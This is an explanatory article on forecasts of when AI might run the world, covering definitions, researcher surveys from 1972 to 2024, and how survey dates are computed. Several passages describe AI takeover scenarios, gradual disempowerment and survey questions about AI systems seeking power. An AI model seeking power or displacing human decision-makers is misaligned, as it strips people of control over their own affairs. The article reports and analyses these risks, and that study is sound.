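# Could AI systems run the world by about 2050 rather than 2100? Forecasts, expert surveys and arguments

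## What would it mean for AI systems to run the world, and what do the dates measure?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on society. Computer scientists have made such forecasts since their field began in the 1950s, and economists, philosophers, AI companies and amateur forecasters now make them too. Around 2020 most published dates fell between the middle and the end of this century, but some forecasters now give dates before 2030. Most forecasters have estimated when machines will be able to do people's work. Few have estimated when, if ever, AI systems will run the world, in the sense of making most of the large decisions in the economy and in politics. Readers often confuse the two, but a machine could be able to do a job long before anyone hands it over.

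An AI system could supply the numbers behind a retailer's weekly prices and investment in a new warehouse, a chief executive's closure of a division, a finance ministry's budget, or a commander's missile strike without making any of those decisions. A pricing program that moves prices within limits and toward a goal that a manager chose is carrying out her decision. The program makes the decision once it also picks the limits and the goal, or once she approves whatever it proposes because she has no basis left for refusing. Likewise, an AI system might draft every line of a budget, but politicians are still deciding if the cabinet fights over the totals and the legislature rewrites a third of them.

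A practical test of whether an AI system makes a decision is whether the outcome would change if the responsible person disagreed with the system. For AI to be making most large decisions, that disagreement would have to make no difference across most of the world's invested capital, large companies, public budgets and armed forces. Decisions have to be weighted by their consequences, because in a simple count millions of trivial price changes would count for more than one decision to go to war.

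AI systems can do much of the work while people still make the decisions. Large language models (AI systems that learn from and produce text) wrote most of the prose in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND. The researchers set the direction, corrected false citations and outdated facts, and took responsibility for the result.

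### Ability, reliance and control

AI could pass three distinct thresholds. Ability means that AI can do the work. Reliance means that society depends on AI to do it, so that a return to human workers would be slow, costly or impossible. Control means that people can no longer overrule the AI in practice. Strictly speaking, AI runs the world only once it has control, but people often use the phrase more loosely to mean reliance.

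A technology can be capable of a task for decades before people rely on it. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. They doubt that AI will take that long, because companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system might help with its own adoption. But a company may hold back a powerful model for legal or strategic reasons, in which case the ability exists only inside that company.

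People can rely on an AI system without giving it control. An airline might use software that resets every fare many times a day. Staff could not do this by hand, and the airline would lose money within hours if the software stopped. But a manager could still cap the fares the same afternoon, and the software would apply the cap.

AI could also have control without any legal authority. Formal authority is the legal right to decide, while effective control belongs to whoever's judgment settles the outcome. Suppose the law requires an officer to approve every strike. A system ranks the targets using more data than anyone could read in the time, and the officer has ninety seconds to review each one. She approves all four hundred. She has formal authority, but the system has effective control because its ranking determined the targets. Conversely, a legislature could give an AI system the legal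 power to set a tax rate while ministers write its instructions to get the rate they want.

The thresholds need not arrive in order. An AI system might seize control of institutions that had never depended on it. Or people might lose their influence without any seizure of power, through many separate decisions to rely on AI. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment.

### What the standard terms measure

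Forecasters use five main terms for the event they are dating. The broadest is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, used it for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which a system can satisfy in any one of these ways:

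- It can do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology, where that technology goes on to drive such a change.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the change, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky wanted the term "transformative AI" to cover systems that lack many human abilities, since outstanding performance in a few fields, such as designing experiments, might be enough to make a system transformative. Later writers have used the term more loosely. In *Beyond the AI Hype*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations found uses ranging from the reorganization of single industries to Karnofsky's original meaning, so a date for "transformative AI" means little unless the reader knows which definition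 it uses.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but here too definitions differ. Sarma and colleagues list several. OpenAI's concerns most economically valuable work, while others require a system to form and pursue complex goals independently. One research group scores models against a psychological theory of human intelligence, and by that measure GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%.

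Surveys of AI researchers use stricter wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when the same is true of every occupation. The respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although the two definitions sound nearly identical. An older survey used "HLMI" for a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier, so the dates from the two surveys are not directly comparable. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

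AGI, HLMI, FAOL and superintelligence are all levels of ability. Transformative AI is defined mostly by its effects, above all economic ones, though parts of Karnofsky's detailed definition also concern ability. None of the five requires people to have lost the power to overrule machines. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption," so their definitions don't require people to rely on AI or AI to be in control. They also told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Voters may well want presidents and judges to be human too, in which case HLMI could arrive while people still hold the main political offices.

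Some definitions come closer to AI control but still fall short of it. Karnofsky's mention of surveillance and weapons covers large shifts of power, but that power could go to the people who own the systems. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, uses as one marker the point when AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals were not the ones people intended. This marks only the ability to take control, and a commenter on his essay objected that people might argue for years over whether AI had reached it. RAND's scheme has no stage for control, but it separates the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workplaces, and the start of measurable social change. Under this scheme, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

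When researchers ask about control, they tend to ask for a probability without a date. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%. Dated warnings are rarer. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one from November 2026, in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months. He was describing a risk within that period, not giving a median date for a takeover.

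### How to read a forecast date

A single forecast year summarizes a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Grace and colleagues built their curve from three points per respondent, for example the years by which the respondent thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's points and then averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

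Here is an invented forecast for some milestone, made at the end of 2026:

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 24% | 24% |
| 2031–2040 | 26% | 50% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 70% |
| 2061–2100 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2100, or never | 15% | |

The median year is 2040, because the chances before and after it are equal. The most likely single year, called the mode, can be much earlier. If 2029 has an 8% chance and every other year has less, 2029 is the mode, even though the forecaster thinks the milestone is unlikely to arrive that year. If the chance in 2041–2060 is spread evenly across those years, the chance of arrival by 2050 is 60%. So a forecaster with one settled opinion could truthfully answer "most likely 2029," "2040," "probably by 2050" or "very probably by 2100," depending on the question.

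Newspapers have confused these quantities. In April 2025 a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances explosively in 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then had a median forecast of 2028 for AGI, and his co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers compared its median-based results with the scenario's year and reported a delay, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The medians had moved later, to about the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, but that change should be measured from the earlier medians, not from 2027.

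A median also doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. Ord divided one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential terms and found a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% after that. Anyone who planned only for the median year would be unprepared for most of those outcomes.

Many forecasts are also conditional. HLMI respondents were asked to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption," an instruction the FAOL questions did not include, and the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its latest dates. Such a condition can move a date by years. Suppose the invented curve is the forecast for a world without a slowdown, and a slowdown has a 30% chance of occurring. If one occurs, the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2060. The overall chance by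 2040 is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%, and the median moves from 2040 to about 2048. The possibility of a war, a treaty or a financial crash would shift the date in the same way, and people can easily quote a conditional date as though it already allowed for such events.

### Why 2050 and 2100 became the markers

The years 2050 and 2100 are round numbers that happened to fall near the middle and the far end of forecasts made around 2020. An influential 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra had a median of about 2050. Roser, in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, describes a 2022 survey in which half the experts gave a date before 2061 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and 90% gave a date within a hundred years. Other dates depend on when a forecast was made. Open Philanthropy, for example, often used 2036 because it was twenty years after its first estimate,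 in 2016.

The year 2100 is prominent largely because of a 2021 series of essays in which Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in human history. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he gave more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He was forecasting AI that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. He first had to address the feeling that such a claim is too wild to believe.

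One reason for that feeling is that humans have existed for at least 500 centuries and may exist for far longer, so any given century seems very unlikely to be the most important. Karnofsky replied that if humanity is likely to found a lasting galaxy-wide civilization within the next thousand centuries, then each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He conceded that this was still roughly a hundred times too low for his claim. To close the gap, he argued that the present is unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history and serious work on AI is less than a century old.

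A second argument is based on how young the field is and can be made without knowing how AI works. Success in building transformative AI within the next few decades is much more likely after a few decades of failure than it would be after thousands of years. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a first success within the next *m* years, after *N* years of failure, at *m*/(*N* + *m* + 1). Counting from 1956 to 2021 gives *N* = 65, and so a 19% chance by 2036 and 54% by 2100. These estimates are too high, since the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying. An Open Philanthropy report adapted this kind of reasoning to AI and estimated an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

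Economic output has risen by only a few percent a year for two centuries, which seems to count against Karnofsky's forecast, and he acknowledged that it made him wary of dates before 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

These arguments make transformative AI this century hard to dismiss, but they support a probability well below two-thirds. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gets the rest from a survey of AI researchers, which implied about 70% by 2100, and Cotra's model, which implied about 80%. Anyone who distrusts such surveys and models is left with a probability closer to the 20%.

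Karnofsky also treated the loss of human control as a further step, which few forecasters have done. He gave at least a 50% chance that, if transformative AI arrives this century, humans as we know them will soon afterward stop being the main force in world events. Multiplying this by his probability that transformative AI arrives this century gives at least one chance in three by about 2100. That includes a world run by "digital people," computer simulations of human minds, as well as one run by misaligned AI, so it is not purely a forecast of rule by AI.

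### AI in December 2026

AI systems now speed up AI research but cannot yet replace the people who lead it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from this that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured progress only in AI research, and that other kinds of work may depend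 on data that is hard to collect. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow frontier development, which makes sense only while people can still stop the work.

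## How have AI researchers been asked for dates, and what did they answer?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people who study the evidence closely. An older method, which academics have used since 1972, is to ask many AI researchers the same question and pool their answers. In the main surveys between 2012 and 2023, the pooled year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was always between 2040 and 2061. But the surveys reached different people and defined "human-level" differently, so a later date in one doesn't always mean researchers had changed their minds.

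### The surveys from 1972 to 2019

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, described an early survey in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI had estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. They chose from a list of periods, and nearly all picked 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years. The last option had no upper limit, so someone who chose it could have meant 2030 or 2500.

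Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI and published the answers in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). They asked about four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a written conversation that a judge cannot tell from one with a person), passing third grade, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing human intelligence. Most expected human-level AI within a few decades, though they disagreed strongly about the dates and even the order of the milestones. People who attend a conference on AGI probably think AGI is more achievable than other computer scientists do.

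Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a broader poll from 2012 and 2013. They approached four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied (31%). Respondents estimated when a machine could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." The pooled medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median year for a 50% chance ranged from 2040 among the AGI participants to 2050 among the most-cited authors, so Müller and Bostrom summarize the result as "around 2040-2050." The AGI participants gave 72 of the 170 replies, so they strongly influenced the pooled medians.

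In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed a different sample about a different milestone. It wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. They were selected because they had published there, regardless of their views on AGI. AI Impacts asked them about HLMI in the strict sense, which covers every task and not only most professions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reported the pooled forecast, which gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. The 2061 date is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but this doesn't show that researchers had lost confidence, because the milestone was much harder and the respondents were less committed to AGI.

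Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the next large survey in 2019 and published it as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 524 took part (20%). Their milestone was somewhat easier than HLMI, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The median year for a 50% chance was 2060, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a later survey on the prospects for conscious machines. This date was almost the same as the one from 2016, although an easier milestone should come sooner. Many respondents may have pictured "human-level AI" in general and paid little attention to the definition they were given.

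### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues repeated the 2016 questions in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. In 2022 they wrote to a randomly chosen half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 738 people (17%) replied. For 2023 they added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which brought in a wider range of specialties. They collected about 21,800 names and had working e-mail addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) replied in the two weeks the survey was open.

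Software assigned each respondent a random subset of the questions, which produced 1,714 usable forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, a format that tends to produce later dates. The researchers gave both formats equal weight. They recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years, so the pooled curve includes people who think HLMI is impossible. They dropped answers in which the probability of having reached a milestone fell over time, since that cannot happen.

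Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but they could interpret this differently. A world war that closed laboratories would clearly violate that condition. But one respondent could count a government-ordered pause in AI research as a disruption and leave it out of the forecast, while another could consider it ordinary politics and allow for it.

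Between the two surveys, the pooled year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year from 2016 to 2022. (The 2022 figure was first published as 2059, and Grace and colleagues revised it after small changes to their code and data cleaning.) The year for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. The FAOL date was 2136 in the 2016 survey, and it moved from 2164 to 2116 between the two later ones. In every survey it was more than sixty years later than the HLMI date, perhaps mainly because of differences in wording.

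| Asked in | Replies (response rate) | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | – | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | FAOL | 2037 | 2116 |

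Events in the fourteen months between the surveys are a plausible cause of the 13-year shift. In that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. About 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions closely matched those of the full sample, so the new venues do not explain the shift. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the difference was statistically significant among the respondents who named years for fixed probabilities.

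Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Respondents in both years estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average these dates moved one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. They had less room to move because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later, even though HLMI had moved earlier. If researchers based their HLMI dates on their views about separate skills, the two would probably have moved together. The shift to 2047 therefore seems to reflect a change in general outlook more than revised estimates for particular tasks.

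The 2023 questionnaire also allowed an indirect forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If an area has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years, then at the same pace it needs another *t*(1 − *f*)/*f* years. For example, if a researcher has spent five years in computer vision and thinks it covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the remainder would take another 20 years. The median result was 19 years, which points to about 2042. This is close to the direct HLMI forecast and far from the FAOL one, although it concerns human-level ability in only one area. It also assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first.

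### The 2024 survey and later evidence

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in October 2025, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. They have since appeared in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper's full title adds that AI is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought," which suggests that the dates moved earlier again. These answers, too, predate all the progress of 2025 and 2026. The respondents could not take account of AI speeding up research inside a leading company, which is the main evidence for the AI Futures Project's latest dates.

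In a smaller survey from 2024, 63% of AI researchers thought AGI would arrive within 20 years, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). This figure is the share of researchers who expected AGI by 2044, not the probability they gave it. The median respondent therefore expected AGI by then, which is roughly in line with the HLMI answers of 2023.

More recent studies have mostly asked about other things. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how large AI's effects would be. Sarma and colleagues report that the median panelist expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which would place it among the most important inventions of a hundred years. AI could be that important whether or not machines could do every job.

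*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when it would happen, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish a median for the field, but they suggest that a survey's result depends on how many of its respondents work at the leading companies.

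Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when Grace and her co-authors asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. The samples and questions differ, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks. But if researchers' views make a slowdown more likely, forecasts that assume no slowdown become less reliable.

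### Region and seniority

Researchers who studied in Asia have consistently given earlier dates. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The gap was far larger in 2016, when respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. The cause is unknown, but a survey with more respondents educated in Asia would probably produce an earlier pooled date even if nobody had changed their mind.

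Seniority seems to matter much less. In the 2016 survey, neither a researcher's career length nor their citation count predicted their HLMI date. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey did give a later date than the AGI participants, but the two groups also differed in how much they cared about AGI. In 2023, seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

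Individual answers differ far more than these group averages, and some respondents may not have realized how much. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot."

### Who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the people who received an invitation did not reply, and the results suffer from non-response bias if those people would have given different answers. A reader with the username "lilly" raised this objection in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). She argued that many AI researchers do not seem very worried about the risks of AI, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently.

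Such a bias could be large. The 15% of people who replied gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If the other 85% would have given it 30%, the figure for everyone would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30%, or 33%, and the 50% date would fall well after 2047.

Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. Across 199 surveys the median rate was 26%, but for lists of more than 20,000 people the expected rate is only about 10%. To attract people with no special interest in the subject, they described the topic only vaguely in the invitation and offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, after a trial in which payment clearly raised the response rate. Most of the groups that they compared replied at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said that they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, which suggests that few were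 campaigners but also means that the rest were forecasting something they had not thought about at length.

The number of people who opened the survey supports the reply. About 3,270 people opened it, and 492 of them left without answering anything. Some 15,000 others never saw a question, so if a lack of worry about AI kept them away, they must have been reacting to a vague e-mail or to what they already knew of the project. They could have known of it, because the 2016 survey became the 16th most-discussed scientific paper of 2017, as AI Impacts points out. Similar response rates across groups don't rule out this bias either, since the people who replied might differ in outlook from colleagues of the same age, country and specialty.

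The objection is also stronger for questions about risk than for questions about dates. A researcher may be unworried because HLMI seems a century away, or because it seems close and likely to go well. Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveys may instead over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. If so, the median for the whole field would be later than 2047, though nobody knows by how much.

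### Did anyone ask when AI would be in charge?

None of these surveys included a question about when AI would make most large economic or political decisions. The question with the closest wording is from 2023, when 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In one scenario, AI systems with the wrong goals gain great power and "reduce the role of humans in making decisions." Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, and this one came tenth, far below false information, which 86% of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents may have rated it low because they thought it was unlikely or because they thought it would do little harm. The scenario also excludes AI systems that behave as intended and gain power because people choose to rely on them.

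Other questions came closer to asking for a date, but they described a different event. In 2023 one group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within the next 100 years (by 2123). The question combined extinction with outcomes in which people survive but lose power, and it left out any transfer of power that people could later reverse.

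The answers to such questions are not very stable either. A second group estimated the chance of the same outcome with no time limit and also gave a median of 5%. A third group considered only cases caused by humans being unable to control AI, and gave a median of 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the mention of control must have made the danger seem more real, unless the third group happened to be more worried.

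Respondents also considered eleven traits that AI systems might have in 2043. The only one to which their median answer gave less than even odds was that at least some of the most advanced systems would "take actions to attain power," which is still far short of holding it.

Two surveys outside the AI Impacts series touched on the same subject. About half of Michie's respondents called the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language and computing, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part. Those who agreed must have thought it plausible that AI would make decisions of enormous consequence before 2100, whether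 people let it or failed to stop it. But AI could cause such a catastrophe with a single decision while people still made nearly all the others.

The surveys offer an indirect clue about how soon AI might take control once it is capable enough. Respondents in 2023 gave AI a median 10% chance of becoming vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a median 60% chance within thirty years. By these estimates, if HLMI arrived in 2047, AI would be more likely than not to reach that level by 2077. People would find it hard to check such a system's decisions, but the respondents did not estimate how long people would keep trying to.

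## Why did one survey give both 2047 and 2116?

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task (HLMI) by 2047 and every occupation (FAOL) by 2116, 69 years later. But an occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. For example, a machine could do a surgeon's job if it could examine patients, read scans, operate and talk to families better and more cheaply than she does. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it could come earlier, since some tasks are not part of anyone's job.

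The two dates came from different people. Software randomly gave the HLMI question to some respondents and the FAOL question to others, in a ratio of about two to one, so nobody had the chance to compare them. Random assignment makes groups of this size nearly alike in age, country and outlook, which means that the gap must come from the questions. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2016 and 2022:

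| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so those dates are rougher than the one from 2023. The two groups disagreed less about how soon full automation might come than about how long it might take, since the gap between their dates for a 10% chance is much smaller, between 10 and 21 years.

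### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what caused the gap between the two dates. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. The researchers have suggested several ways respondents might have understood the questions differently, and other results from the survey help test these suggestions.

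After trying out the questions on test respondents, the researchers suspected that people picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Anyone who expects robots to lag behind software would then give FAOL a later date. But the FAOL respondents also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and few seem to have chosen manual work. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Surgeons and nurses work with their hands, but most of the other jobs need little manual skill.

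Respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like an economy in which machines have already replaced everyone, but the definition only requires that such machines "could be built." Sarma and colleagues, professional researchers who had the definition in front of them, made this mistake when they wrote that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. If many respondents read it the same way, 2047 is when they expect machines to be able to do all the work, and 2116 is closer to when they expect people to rely on machines to do it. Mowshowitz found such a long delay hard to believe, and in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* he asked whether respondents really expected people to leave AI that does everything better mostly unused for generations, or whether they expected people to bar it from some jobs.

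Another difference is that only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the gap only if respondents thought a disruption was very likely. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original calculation and found that the FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve had passed 50%. If a disruption would make full automation impossible, respondents would have to give it a 60% chance by 2051 to bring 50% down to 20%, since 0.4 × 50% = 20%. The survey did not include a question about this, but few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic about the future of science.

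The order of the questions probably mattered more. Before respondents gave a date for FAOL, they estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named one of the last occupations to become automatable and gave a date for that too. A forecast about every occupation depends entirely on the hardest one to automate, which these respondents had just tried to identify. The HLMI respondents had not done this, and their answers suggest that they were not thinking about the hardest tasks. They expected machines to be able to do every task in 24 years, but the pooled forecast for one task, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, was 27 years.

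Changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys are also consistent with people taking their FAOL date from the hardest job they could think of. Among respondents who named years, the average time to a 50% chance, leaving out extreme answers, fell by 38 years for FAOL and 32 years for the last occupation, but by only 12 years for HLMI. This is weak evidence, however, because distant dates can move by more years than near ones.

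The preparatory questions are therefore the explanation that best fits the evidence, and confusion with adoption probably adds to their effect. A simple experiment could separate the two by giving half of the FAOL respondents the final question without the examples. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged so that it can compare results between years, but this has also repeated the ambiguity.

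### Asking for a year or for a probability

A second framing effect runs through all the dates in the survey, because half of the respondents named years for fixed probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. The software kept each person in one format throughout. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any processing:

| Format | Median answers for HLMI | Median answers for FAOL |
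|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

When respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, their median answer was that HLMI would reach even odds in 20 years. When others were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, their median answers were only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the fixed-probability format gave a 50% date of about 2040 and the fixed-year format gave about 2057. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which attracted far more attention.

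The effect also appears in forecasts about a familiar job, retail sales. Among people who gave a probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But among people who named the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts. People asked to name a year may focus on how the milestone could be reached, while people asked to give a probability for a nearby year may think first of the ways it could fail to happen. Weighting the two formats equally is reasonable when there is no evidence for either, but the 2047 date depends on that choice. The format does not explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the gap is large in both rows of the table.

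Other groups are sensitive to wording too. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found an effect this extreme, and that even if the effect is real, it does not show which answers are more reliable. But Grace and colleagues accept that large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the pooled ones.

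### How individual answers become one curve

Each respondent gave only three points. An analyst has to draw a complete curve through or near each person's points before combining answers in different formats or finding a probability for a year that nobody asked about.

The gamma distribution that Grace and colleagues fitted is a family of smooth curves that start at zero and rise toward 100%. For each respondent, a computer searches for the curve *F* that makes the following sum as small as possible, where *t* is the number of years and *p* the probability at each of the three points:

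(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually misses the third, sometimes badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, raising the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to one. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He replaced them with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, but this hardly changed the pooled result.

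The next step matters much more. For each future year, the analyst has to turn all the respondents' probabilities into one number, and can do this with the mean or the median. Take three invented respondents:

| | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 99% |
| Ben | 30% | 90% |
| Chloe | 5% | 20% |
| **Mean** | 38% | 70% |
| **Median** | 30% | 90% |

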